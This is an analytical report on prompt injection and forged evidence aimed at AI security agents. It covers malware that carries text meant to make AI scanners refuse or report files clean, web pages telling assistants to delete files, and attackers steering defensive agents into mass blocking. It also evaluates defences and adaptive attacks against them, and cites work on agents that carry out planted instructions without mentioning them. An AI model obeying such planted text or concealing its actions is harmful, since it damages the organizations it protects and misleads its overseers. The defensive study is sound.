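In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave a file from the same campaign to several models. Every set-up that used Claude refused to complete the analysis. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a safety filter blocked the answer when Cohen used the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and reported the malware. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin to point out the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. The trick therefore hides malware only from a scanner that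 counts a refusal as a clean result.

Two groups that researchers link to governments have used the same approach. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers, and attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and repeated failures, written to make an AI agent abandon or shorten its analysis. SentinelLABS worked from the program's code and doesn't report trying the messages on an agent. ESET found a decoy request about nuclear weapons, a technique it calls GuardBreaker, in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine.

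One campaign can have both aims. ESET notes that another company, StepSecurity, found a prompt in the Hades campaign that told the model to report the package as clean.

Text meant to stall an agent could also trigger a response if the defender's rules allow it. Cohen advises security teams to treat an injection attempt as a sign that a file is malicious, which is sensible for a package from a stranger. But if an agent automatically removes every file containing such text, someone could plant the text in harmless files to get them removed, just as virus scanners deleted harmless files with planted signatures. ESET suggests a milder version, in which attackers steer agents towards actions that need human review and benefit from the delay.

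### Attempts to cause damage

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injected instructions on public web pages. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for phrases typical of such instructions. They had Gemini classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Most matches in early trials were articles about prompt injection. The real attempts included pranks, efforts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer.

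The file-deleting instructions were meant to cause a destructive action, but they targeted the assistants that ordinary people use for browsing, not security agents. Google thought they were unlikely to work and that most came from people experimenting or joking. The number of malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the rise could reflect a small number of pages. The scan left out most social media. It also searched for known phrases, so it could not have found false evidence that contains no instruction.

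Other researchers broadly agree. Unit 42 found text on live websites whose aims included data destruction and denial of service. It grades the attempts by the harm they were meant to do, because defenders rarely see which ones succeed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) describes such text as a growing source of tension between AI automation and the websites it reads, which fits Google's scan, where many site owners wanted agents to leave. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organized tooling, though neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

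In the nearest real case, attackers turned a defender's response into damage without relying on an AI agent. Mini Shai-Hulud, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, stole tokens, which are keys that let software use a developer's account on the code-hosting site GitHub. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* explains that the malware also left a program on the developer's machine that checked every 60 seconds whether the token still worked, and would delete the developer's home folder if it did not. Security teams normally revoke a stolen token immediately, which would have triggered the deletion.

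SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* reports the same trap in an attack toolkit. A SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry calls it malware that "punishes remediation". According to Orca Security, the Hades packages contained both this trap and text for AI analysers. Orca considers the trap a form of extortion, meant to discourage teams from replacing stolen credentials.

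The attackers wanted to delay the response, whereas someone planning a mass outage would want to hurry it. Even so, a defensive agent with permission to revoke tokens could have triggered the deletion on one infected machine after another. An agent can therefore cause damage even when its verdict is correct, as it would have been here, because the tokens really were stolen.

### What an attacker would gain

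One reason to expect such an attack is that adding a comment to a file or a line to a stranger's web logs takes almost no money or effort. Google says that attackers used to find indirect injection difficult and unreliable, but expects this to change as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their work. Sophos (2026) describes one attacker whose AI agents reduced weeks of trial and error to days. Agents could speed up payload testing in the same way. But the attacker first needs a realistic copy of the targets' agents, and a commercial security product is harder to obtain than a chatbot, so a payload that works on many organizations may still be difficult or expensive to develop.

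Using the victim's own tools also helps conceal the attacker. The command that isolates a machine comes from the organization's security software, through an authorized account, so investigators have no obvious intruder to look for. This probably delays identification more than it prevents it. The planted text stays in a log or mailbox, usually with the address it came from, and volunteers eventually traced the forged packets in the Tor case. An attacker who sent the text from a hijacked computer would be harder to find.

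A government that wanted to disrupt another country's hospitals or payment systems might value an outage that looks like a software fault. Gaslight and GuardBreaker show that groups aligned with governments already write text aimed at AI systems, but so far they have done it to protect fairly ordinary malware.

Extortion would work better against a widely used service than against an organization that runs its own agents. The organization can make most of the threat ineffective by requiring approval before its agents act. A widely used service, such as a payment company, can't change the settings of its customers' agents, so it has more reason to fear that they will block it again. But the extortionist has to prove that the threat is real, and doing so may reveal the method.

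An intruder might also set off false alarms in one part of a network to keep the SOC busy while copying data from another. This is risky because the agents could isolate the machine the intruder is using, and a wave of outages brings in people who would otherwise not be looking. It makes more sense at the end of a theft, when the intruder no longer needs access.

The number of suitable targets is probably growing. *Mandiant's 2026 Threats Report* (2026), an outline of Mandiant's yearly review of its investigations, cites a 22-second "handoff" in ransomware attacks as a reason automated response has become more valuable. No person can approve an action that quickly, so organizations under this pressure will let their agents do more without approval.

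### Why most attackers would choose something else

Most intruders want to stay unnoticed, and an outage prompts people to look for them. In its review, Mandiant warns of attackers who may remain in a network for over a year. Sophos finds that intruders still get in, move between machines and take data out, as they did before AI. The text in the malware cases served the same purpose. This is strong evidence about thieves but weaker evidence about people who never enter the network, such as whoever forged the Tor relays' addresses. The evidence also partly reflects where researchers look, since people who study malware will mostly find text that helps malware.

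Someone who only wants to take a company offline can flood its website with traffic. The attacker can rent the means to do this from criminals, choose the target, and see immediately whether the site has gone down. If the site is poorly protected, this is easier than misleading hundreds of agents into blocking the company. But such a block lasts until each organization lifts it, even if the attacker has stopped, and the company's protection against floods can't help because the blocked customers' traffic never arrives. Misled agents could also disable an employee's account or delete a file, which a flood of web traffic can't do.

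Using a payload also exposes it, and defenders can then search for the text. So far this hasn't discouraged attackers. Several groups were using text aimed at AI readers within about a year of Check Point's report, even though the idea was well known by then. Attackers can easily reword a payload, and some defences are narrow. Apple's rule against Gaslight, for example, matches only that exact file, so it would miss a copy with one byte changed. Attackers would lose more by exposing a payload in a mass outage, because they would have spent more effort on it and vendors would change their products after the first large event. An attacker who needs only one afternoon of disruption might accept that loss.

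A more serious problem is that attackers have little control over which organizations they harm. An outsider can't see which organizations use which agents, or what those agents are allowed to do without approval. In Cohen's test, Gemini gave or withheld an answer depending only on how he had connected to it. The attacker's text might also mislead agents in the attacker's own country. An attacker who wants many organizations to block one company can at least choose the company, but can't control how many organizations will block it.

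Provoking an outage therefore suits few of today's attackers. Thieves would be worse off, and vandals have easier options. The attackers most likely to try it are governments intent on sabotage and extortionists who threaten a widely used service. They are much rarer than thieves, but just one of them could cause a mass outage.

### What a lack of reports can show

An attack on a security agent could be recorded under an explanation that is partly true but leaves out the attacker. Suppose an agent isolates 40 healthy machines because of text an attacker put in a log. The SOC releases the machines and probably closes the case as a false positive. If somebody had recently changed the agent's permissions, the team might record a misconfiguration. If several customers of one vendor complain on the same day, the vendor might correct its product and announce that it had a fault.

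Investigators have good reason to suspect a malfunction first, because agents also disrupt businesses without any attacker. In one case from Mandiant's findings, summarized by Help Net Security, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive requests in under an hour and interrupted business transactions. To discover planted text, an investigator would have to find out what the agent had read and check the original records instead of the agent's summary.

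Those records may not last, since organizations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, according to Mandiant's review. Short retention matters little on the day of an outage, but it would prevent a team from rechecking last year's false positives once the method became known.

Public lists of incidents also have gaps. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) because the case explicitly involved an AI system. An outage that the victim described as a firewall error would not meet that criterion. The entry's AI-generated summary also overstates the evidence by stating that the malware causes AI tools to misread or abandon their analysis, when SentinelLABS reported only that it was designed to do so.

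Malware is more likely to become public than log entries that misled an agent. Skynet and Gaslight both appeared on VirusTotal, but organizations don't routinely share such log entries.

A lack of reports would be fairly good evidence that no very large outage of this kind had occurred, but poor evidence that no single organization had suffered one. Suppose, for illustration, that each affected organization has a 1% chance of finding the planted text and publishing it. If ten organizations had each had a separate incident, there would be about a 90% chance that none had reported it. If one text had affected 300 organizations and they investigated independently, that chance would be only about 5%. It would be much higher if they all accepted a vendor's explanation that its product was at fault.

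## Keeping attacker text from choosing the action

To interrupt an attack, an organization can clean the text of a log entry before its agent reads it, label or filter the text, train the model to disregard instructions in it, or check the agent's command before any machine runs it. Researchers have mostly tested these safeguards against injected instructions. False evidence contains no instruction, so a safeguard that reliably stops injections may do nothing against it.

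### Removing what outsiders wrote

The most thorough option is to keep visitors' text away from the model altogether. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool called AIOpsShield to do this for the repair agents they had attacked. Before the agent goes into service, the tool identifies the fields visitors can write to by sending the application many requests containing a unique marker string, then searching all the telemetry for it. If the marker turns up as the user name in a log entry, for example, visitors can write to that field.

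A language model then writes a template for each kind of entry that contained the marker. The template splits the entry into labeled parts. The model works from five versions of the entry, each with different random characters in place of the marker, so that the template doesn't depend on what the marker looked like. Software checks the template against all five versions and prompts the model to try again if the template fails.

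Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each log entry with the templates and replaces the visitor's text with a neutral name such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one user name failed to log in 500 times. Staff can read the original entry.

AIOpsShield produced 228 templates for the three test applications. Pasquini and colleagues' attacks had succeeded in 90% of 180 runs against unprotected agents, but none worked when they repeated them with the tool in place. To check whether the tool hindered normal work, they also gave an agent 12 tasks, three times each, without any attack. The agent completed 18 of the 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

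The method would probably hinder an agent more in a SOC. The 12 tasks involved a misconfigured network port or a missing database user, and a visitor's text doesn't help find either. But a SOC's agent that sees "Request#7" instead of the requested address can't tell a hostile database command from an ordinary page view. Conventional software could inspect the text and pass on only a finding, such as "contains a database command", but the agent would then miss any attack that the software didn't recognize. The method suits emails and threat reports even less, because outsiders wrote nearly all of the text.

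Where it can be used, AIOpsShield is strong protection against injected instructions. Rewording a payload doesn't help the attacker if the model never reads it. The attacker would have to find a field that the marker never reached, or write text that keeps an entry from matching any template, because unmatched entries reach the agent unchanged. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check the templates, and argue that defenders have an advantage because they can read their own application's code.

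AIOpsShield also removes some false evidence, such as Cid's imitated log messages, but it doesn't hide events that the attacker really caused. The failed requests that activated the agent in the original attacks would still activate it, and the agent would still see a sudden rise in errors. The marker reveals only fields that accept text, so AIOpsShield would treat the source address of a forged packet as trustworthy.

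### Marking and filtering the text

If an agent needs the visitor's text, its owner can at least tell the model not to trust it. Pandey and Bhujang compared four ways of handling logs. With tags, they enclosed each field in markers and told the model that the contents were data, not instructions. A scrubber replaced phrases that looked like injected instructions with "FILTERED". With fixed answers, the model could only choose a label or a prewritten sentence. The table's last column, calculated from their results, includes only the two kinds of payload that often worked.

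| How the model received the logs | Attack success, all four kinds of payload | Attack success, forged authority and imitated structure |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 26.6% | 51% |
| Tags | 17.3% | 33% |
| Tags and scrubber | 13.2% | 23% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 11.8% | 24% |

The overall averages overstate how well the defences work because they include overrides and encoded payloads, which rarely worked even without precautions. An attacker who avoided those two attack types would still have succeeded about one time in four against the best defences. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the scrubber and fixed answers together.

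The scrubber reduced the share of summaries spoiled by imitated structure from 75% to 27%. But when the model only had to label the logs, forged authority hid 22% of attacks with the scrubber and 15% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Limiting the model to fixed answers stops it from passing the attacker's wording on to a colleague or another agent, but the model still reads that wording before it chooses an answer.

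Tags could help a little against false evidence because they mark fields that an outsider may have written, but they don't show whether the contents are true. The scrubber would miss a realistic forged log entry because nothing in it looks suspicious.

A separate model can also screen the text before the agent reads it. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, put such a filter between a SOC's log system and the model that investigates its alerts. The filter has to let through logs that describe an attack but block logs that contain instructions to the model. They tested it on 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 harmless log lines. The unprotected model recognized 25% of the hostile inputs when asked to classify them. With the filter, this rose to 94.5%, and one harmless line was wrongly blocked.

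We can probably learn little from these figures about the attacks that matter here. The researchers took all 200 hostile inputs from public collections of requests for harmful content, put them in log entries and disguised some of them. Such requests are easier to spot in a log than a plausible explanation for an incident, and other filters missed most or all of the payloads that Pasquini and colleagues wrote in that style. A false accusation against a supplier would be even harder to catch, because it looks like the log entries the filter should let through.

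The filter also increased the median delay from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds, because text that passes the filter requires three model calls instead of one. Koutidis and colleagues tried to save time by having a smaller model decide which inputs needed the full check. The median delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but the share of hostile inputs caught fell to 58%. They consider the full filter fast enough for responses that wait for a person, but too slow for tasks such as approving logins.

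### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train a model to analyse instructions it finds in evidence instead of obeying them. *SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) did this using pairs of answers to the same poisoned log, email or malware sample. One answer obeyed the planted text and the other analysed it properly. Training made the model more likely to give the second answer. The researchers judged the answers by written principles, such as never running a command found in the evidence.

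Average attack success fell from 80.4% to 4.3% on 51,750 hostile samples. On four attack types left out of training, with 5,000 samples each, the average was 7.9%. The model also became slightly more accurate on 15,000 harmless samples, but took about 23% longer to answer.

The 7.9% is the more useful figure, because the 4.3% may overstate the model's resistance. The paper gives 51,750 as both the number of training pairs and the number of test samples, so the researchers may have tested the model on its training data. The paper also doesn't name the base model, which makes the result hard to check.

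One of the principles forbids the model from exaggerating a threat because of something written in the evidence. That is the right aim for preventing false-positive containment, but the paper doesn't report separately how well the model follows it. Training also can't give a model facts it doesn't have, so even a well-trained model may treat a forged record as real if it is consistent with everything else the agent has read.

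### What happens when the attacker adapts

The tests of tags, scrubbing and filtering used payloads fixed in advance, but a real attacker can see that a payload has failed and write another. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapt in this way. Some of the defences were built to stop injected instructions, and others to stop users seeking harmful answers from a chatbot. Most of the developers had reported attack success close to zero, but Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

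In each round of their automated attacks, a program proposes several payloads, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best payloads to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the successful payloads. In another, the model that writes the payloads also learns from its scores. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

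| Defence | Attack success with fixed payloads | Attack success with adaptive payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks off part of the input | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |

Filters did little better. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many successful payloads looked like ordinary office rules, such as a policy that staff must delete a temporary file whenever they move a meeting. A filter strict enough to catch these would also block many legitimate instructions. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either, though Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a lightweight way to stop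 unsophisticated attackers.

In the cases where the researchers compared automated search with human attackers, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans as a group succeeded every time.

These rates are too high to apply directly to a mass attack on SOCs, because the programs made many attempts and saw the results. In the filter tests, they also saw how confident the filter was. An outsider would get this feedback only by practising on a private copy of the security product. But the low success rates measured with fixed payloads probably overstate how well tags, scrubbing and filtering would hold up against someone who keeps trying.

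Later research has worked on both attacks and defences. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage networks, cites other work in which adaptive attacks defeated several defences, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses groups of agents to carry out such attacks on a larger scale. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests its defence against an attacker who knows everything about the system, while *CoDeL* (2026) and *CoER* (2026) develop the defence together with an attacker that adapts to it. This joint development follows a lesson that Nasr and colleagues draw from image recognition, where training gave real protection only if it included new attacks, and even then only against the sort of attack it included.

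### Binding each action to a trusted field

A SOC can check the model's proposed actions on the assumption that an attacker may have misled it, rather than rely on the model to resist. For every command that changes a system, Nguyen proposes that each detail, such as the address to block, must come from a field that the log system has parsed and marked as trusted. The agent can't take these details from free text or from its own reasoning about that text.

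Suppose a visitor's browser name contains an instruction to block a payment company's address, and the agent follows it by requesting the block. A checking program looks for that address in the trusted fields of the same log entry, finds only the visitor's address, and refuses the request. It can do this without interpreting the browser name or detecting an attack. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) addresses the same problem in agents more generally, where an attacker gets an agent to use a suitable tool with harmful parameters.

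Nguyen tested the complete defence on the eight scenarios, three of which had made the undefended system take harmful actions, and none succeeded. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, because only those three scenarios could show any improvement. Even if the eight were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 37%.

Binding works against injected instructions because it stops an attacker from naming a new target in free text, but the attacker could still persuade the agent to act on a target that is already in a trusted field. For example, the attacker could write that a harmless visitor recorded in the same alert is an intruder.

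#### A trusted field with a false address

Binding also fails when the value in the trusted field is false. Suppose an attacker sends an organization's firewall a few scan packets with the payment company's address as their source. The firewall logs that address in its source field. The system reasonably marks the field as trusted, because nobody can write a sentence in it, the firewall filled it in without error, and the log system parsed it correctly. The agent then requests a block on the address because it appears to be scanning the network. The checking program finds the address in the trusted field and allows the block.

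The mistake is to treat a field as true because a trusted program recorded it. The firewall accurately recorded a source address that the attacker had forged. Accepting source addresses only from completed connections would normally prevent this forgery.

That rule still wouldn't cover every case. Some organizations place an intermediate server in front of their websites, so the log shows that server's address for every visitor. An outsider who attacks the website makes the organization's own server look like the attacker, without forging anything. Similarly, in the fake invoice example, the checking program would find the payment company's domain in a trusted field.

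### Limiting what the agent can do

The system that Koutidis and colleagues built also limits the model to choosing an action from a fixed menu and supplying its target. The model can choose to block an address, stop a running program, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that staff have prepared. Ordinary software, not the model, then checks that the target has the right form and writes the command.

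The menu prevents an attacker from using the agent to run arbitrary commands, such as one that downloads malware. But it offers little protection against a provoked outage, because it includes blocking addresses, deleting files and disabling users, which are actions an attacker would want the agent to take. The validator checks only whether a target looks like an address or a program number, so it would accept a payment company's address. The paper therefore overstates the protection when it says the validator stops attackers from getting the agent to act against harmless targets.

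In a live test, Koutidis and colleagues sent the system 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and it proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six would have blocked the right address. One was to stop a program, but its target came from the wrong field, and the validator would have rejected it. The other four would have blocked the attacker's address when the agent should have disabled a stolen account. The system carried out none of the actions because the researchers had set it to require approval for every one.

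A stronger restriction checks the target of each request against the organization's own records. Addington's prototype, Agent-Lock, checks requests against records of machines, users and approved changes. The machine records include a ranking by importance. If the agent asks to isolate one of the most important machines, such as the server that handles everyone's logins, Agent-Lock refuses, whatever the logs contain. It treats a machine that isn't in the records as one of the most important. This protects machines that somebody forgot to list, but it also protects any unlisted device an intruder connects to the network.

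For other actions, the agent must name the evidence behind its request. Agent-Lock gives each source of evidence a trust score between 0 and 1 and blocks a disruptive action if the score is below a threshold. A browser name would have a low score.

#### Results and gaps

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents, five times each. In the 15 that contained injected instructions or forged entries about the organization's own machines, the rate of harmful or incorrect actions fell from 22% to zero. In another 15 with unusual but harmless activity, it fell from 14% to zero. But Agent-Lock also refused 6% of valid responses to real threats. The check took 54 milliseconds on average, far less than the model took to answer.

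Five of the 15 hostile incidents contained forged entries, so this is the only test of these safeguards that deliberately included false evidence against harmless machines. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the method should work because an attacker who can write to the logs can't change the list of important machines. Addington proves that this protection holds if, among other assumptions, the list is correct and there is no more than one forged log entry per decision. His argument doesn't seem to need the one-entry limit, because the rule doesn't use the logs at all.

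The protection is weaker for outside companies. A payment company, for example, isn't one of the organization's machines, so it won't be in the records unless somebody adds the suppliers the business depends on. Addington's examples of actions covered by the proof also don't include blocking an address. Agent-Lock decides on such blocks mainly by the trust score of the evidence, which an attacker may be able to influence.

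Agent-Lock updates the score after each incident:

new score = (1 − *η*) × old score + *η* × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the evidence proved reliable and 0 if it didn't, and *η* sets how quickly the score changes. Suppose, for illustration, that *η* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.8, and the firewall's source field starts at 0.5. After nine correct reports in a row, its score passes the threshold. An attacker could cause those nine reports with small but genuine attacks, then send packets with a forged address. The source field could then be wrong despite its high score, because it earned that score on honest records. Addington didn't test this scenario.

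The trust scores may also matter more than any other part of the design. When Addington turned off the check on sources, eight of the ten injected instructions succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, since eight of the 15 hostile incidents would be 53%, far more than the 22% for an agent with no safeguards. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but Addington may have counted any action that Agent-Lock approved as a success in this test, and only harmful actions that the agent carried out in the main results.

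Addington's test also left out the part of Agent-Lock that checks several actions together. That part is meant to block any series of actions that would cut off the systems needed for monitoring and logins, even if each action alone would be acceptable.

### What a human approver sees

A person can catch mistakes that all of these checks miss, but only with information that the attacker hasn't shaped. The agent's summary often isn't enough. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, imitated structure spoiled 38% of summaries even with tags and fixed answers.

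The summary may also leave out part of what the agent did. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) studies attacks in which an agent carries out a planted instruction and never mentions it in its reply. The paper cites earlier research showing that an agent's text does not reliably show which tools it uses. An approver should see the exact command and its target, taken from the software that will run it, instead of the agent's description.

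Approvers also get tired. In Koutidis and colleagues' live test, 36 of the 41 approval requests were to block the same attacker's address. Someone who has correctly approved 36 such requests may not look closely at the next one, even if it would block a supplier. The system could combine the repeated requests into one so a new target stands out.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the screen show where each piece of text came from, and that a model cite the specific fields behind any verdict that an event is harmless. Citing the fields would also be useful when the verdict is that something is malicious. In the payment example, the approver would see that the only evidence against the domain came from a program that a stranger had emailed. The screen could also show the organization's own connection records for the domain, which the attacker couldn't have written.

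## Keeping many organizations from making the same mistake

Some agents will take the wrong action whatever safeguards they have, but feed operators, security vendors and customers can all make it less likely that many do so at once. Feed operators already check what they pass on. Most of the other measures are proposals that nobody appears to have tested on language-model agents.

### Checking reports before subscribers get them

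CrowdSec runs a shared list of hostile internet addresses. More than 300,000 copies of its software monitor the logs of real servers and together report over 60 million signs of attack a day. Each report contains only the address, the time and the name of the detection rule that fired. Because the attacker's text never leaves the server, nobody can use the list to send instructions to subscribers' agents, although a false address could still reach subscribers.

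To prevent that, CrowdSec counts reports only from contributors with at least six months of accurate, active reporting. An address needs reports from at least 50 of them, on many different networks, and some rules require many more. CrowdSec also compares contributors' reports with data from its own decoy servers. It claims its lists contain no false positives, but offers no measurement to support this.

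According to CrowdSec's *Community Blocklist*, a report counts only if it comes from an official, unmodified detection rule. CrowdSec checks this by comparing the rule's fingerprint with the published one. The contributor's software supplies the fingerprint, so the check should catch edited rules but perhaps not deliberately false reports. An attacker could run 50 servers, report honestly for six months and then lie. At an assumed $5 a month per server, this would cost $1,500, which might deter a vandal but not a government. The attack may once have been easier, because CrowdSec has also described a scheme in which the most trusted contributors could publish without validation.

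### Honest reports with one attacker behind them

Fifty honest contributors can all be wrong if one person deceives them. For example, the attacker who forged the Tor relays' addresses caused complaints from unrelated networks. CrowdSec allows for this by rating how easily an attacker could forge the source address that each rule records. It also rates its confidence in each rule from 0 to 3, and counts none, a quarter, half or all of the reports accordingly.

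Giving reports less weight does little to protect against deliberate forgery. If the rule requires 50 full-weight reports and each report counts for a quarter, the attacker needs 200, which takes only a few more packets. The rule has to give reports no weight if the address is easy to forge.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA takes a different approach in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a system through which organizations exchange indicators. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) describes how it grades an indicator that someone has reported as malicious:

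1. If the indicator is on a list of items known to be harmless, the grade is "improbable".
2. Otherwise, if CISA has observed the indicator itself, the grade is "confirmed".
3. Otherwise, if an analyst has already verified it, the grade is "probably true".
4. Otherwise, the grade is "possibly true" if another source confirms it and "doubtfully true" if none does.

Subscribers can use the grades to decide which indicators to act on. The grade for a false accusation against a payment company depends almost entirely on the first step. If the company isn't on the list, CISA's sensors may well have observed its domain, because so many people use it. If ordinary traffic counts as an observation, the false entry gets the highest grade because the company is popular. The agent in the fake invoice example made the same mistake when it treated 400 machines' normal connections as an outbreak.

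CISA's method also ignores the submitter's reputation. An attacker therefore gains nothing by building one up, but a newcomer's report counts as much as a large bank's. Subscribers can't easily correct for this because AIS anonymizes submissions by default, according to CISA's *How to share Cyber Threat Information through AIS*. They may not know when two matching reports come from the same organization.

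Independent confirmation also requires enough participants. SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA* reports that the number of participants in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) fell from 304 to 135 between 2020 and 2022. The law that protects American companies from liability when they share indicators could lapse. Congress has extended it only through December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

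A subscriber could instead act only when two feeds list the same indicator, but would then discard nearly all indicators and get the rest late. *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman and colleagues' comparison of two leading paid feeds, found that few indicators appeared in both, and that those that did reached the second feed a month after the first on average. The two feeds also might not be independent. DNSFilter's *Analyzing a third party threat feed portfolio* found a large overlap among a few feeds and suggests data-sharing agreements as one possible reason.

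The evidence required to block a domain or service should depend on how widely it is used. One good report could be enough to block a domain that nobody used before yesterday, but blocking a service that thousands of organizations use should require evidence from several sources that one attacker couldn't have reached.

### Services that software should not block by itself

MISP, free software that many organizations use to share indicators, comes with lists of items that often cause false alarms. The lists include the websites of large German companies and the servers that computers contact to check whether a website's security certificate is still valid. Blocking those servers could cause trouble for many unrelated websites. CrowdSec similarly excludes DNS resolvers and the delivery networks that serve many companies' web pages.

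These lists began as a response to ordinary mistakes. The SANS Internet Storm Center gives the example of an organization that forbids public DNS services and so lists them as indicators. A second organization that uses those services gets false alarms if it imports the indicators without checking them.

Software may still block an indicator that is on a MISP list. MISP displays a warning for a listed indicator. It can also leave the indicator out when other software requests the data, but this depends on the type of request and the settings, so CIRCL, the Luxembourg response center that develops MISP, advises users to check both. CIRCL's *MISP Foundations for Integration* (2026) also recommends sending detection tools only the entries they should act on. An agent that requests every entry to investigate an alert might therefore receive a dangerous one that isn't sent to the firewall.

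Criminals also host malware on well-known services, so a list of services that agents could never block would give them a safe place to host it. Requiring a person's approval before an agent blocks a listed service avoids this. Customers need to add their own suppliers to the list, because a general list is unlikely to include a regional payroll company that 500 hospitals depend on.

### Expiry and withdrawal

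Criminals abandon addresses, and someone harmless may use them next. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* warns that alerting on old indicators increases the risk of false positives. MISP can therefore lower an indicator's score as it ages. CIRCL's *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024) gives this formula:

score = base score × [1 − (*t*/*τ*)^(1/*δ*)]

Here *t* is the time since the last sighting or update, *τ* is the indicator's lifetime, and *δ* sets how quickly the score falls. Suppose the base score is 80, the lifetime is 30 days, *δ* is 1, and software ignores indicators that score below 30. An indicator then expires after about 19 days.

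Every new sighting resets the score to 80, so an attacker who causes one every two weeks can keep a false entry active indefinitely. If the entry names a popular service, the attacker may not need to do anything, because detection software can report sightings automatically and employees' normal use of the service could keep producing them. In the 2024 version, reporting an entry as a false positive didn't lower its score, but CIRCL listed that change as a future improvement.

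CrowdSec removes addresses automatically when reports stop, but removing an entry from a feed helps only when subscribers' software detects the change and lifts its blocks. A customer that checks once a day could keep a false block for another day. Customers could avoid this by making each automatic block on a shared service expire after, say, an hour unless a person renews it. The payment company would then get its customers back without contacting each one. Microsoft already ends some automatic isolations after a set time. Customers would also need a rule to stop the agent from reading the same text and blocking the service again.

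### Noticing the same rare action at many customers

One SOC sees only its own agent block the payment company's domain, but the vendor might see 300 customers' agents request that block within ten minutes. The vendor could set a limit on such requests and hold any beyond it until a person has checked them. With a limit of ten and requests arriving evenly, the hold would begin after 20 seconds and protect the other 290 organizations.

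An attacker could respond by spreading the requests over a day, at about 12 or 13 an hour, to stay under a limit of 20 an hour. The vendor should therefore also count how many blocks on outside companies are still in force, because they accumulate until somebody lifts them.

A sudden wave of identical requests may be correct. When criminals send the same malware to thousands of organizations, for example, every organization's agent should block the domain that controls it. The vendor could use the domain's history to tell such requests from ones an attacker has caused. It should allow the blocks if only the malware has ever contacted the domain, and hold them if customers' staff have used the domain for years. This rule fails when criminals take over a trusted service, such as the update server for a popular program, because every organization then urgently needs to block it.

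Mail providers compare messages across customers. It is unclear whether any vendor does the same with agents' containment actions, and there seems to be no published test of this approach.

### Spacing out the responses

A vendor can also keep organizations from acting simultaneously by giving each one a random delay. Suppose agents at 1,000 organizations would all block the same service, each after a random delay of up to an hour, and the vendor needs 15 minutes after the first block to notice the mistake and cancel the rest. About 250 organizations would block the service. But the delay also slows the response to a real attack by 30 minutes on average, about as long as it took to stop attacks with human review in Canale's simulation.

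In this example, a small first group works better. Ten organizations block the service while the other 990 wait 15 minutes. A mistake then affects only ten, and a real attacker gets 15 extra minutes at the others instead of an average of 30. Software companies often release updates to a few customers first for the same reason.

The first group has to be large enough to reveal the mistake. If one organization in ten uses the payment company, there is about a 35% chance that a group of ten randomly chosen organizations includes none of its customers, in which case nobody would notice a problem. With 50 organizations, the chance is about 0.5%. Somebody also has to monitor the group.

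Staggering responses across organizations is a poor choice for actions against a single machine. If a laptop is encrypting files, its owner gains nothing from waiting to see what happens elsewhere. The agent could isolate the laptop immediately and delay only the block on any shared service.

### Different models and products

If organizations use different models, a text that works on only one model can't mislead them all. Suppose 1,000 organizations are divided equally among four models, and the text misleads 20% of the agents on one model and none on the others. It would affect 50 organizations, compared with 200 if they all used the vulnerable model. An attacker could still reach 200 by finding a text for each model, but that takes more work. Some texts also work on several models, as Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed.

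In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Software engineers had hoped that this kind of diversity would make the versions fail on different inputs, so that a vote among them would hardly ever be wrong. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions from the same specification. Each version was reliable by itself, but in a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

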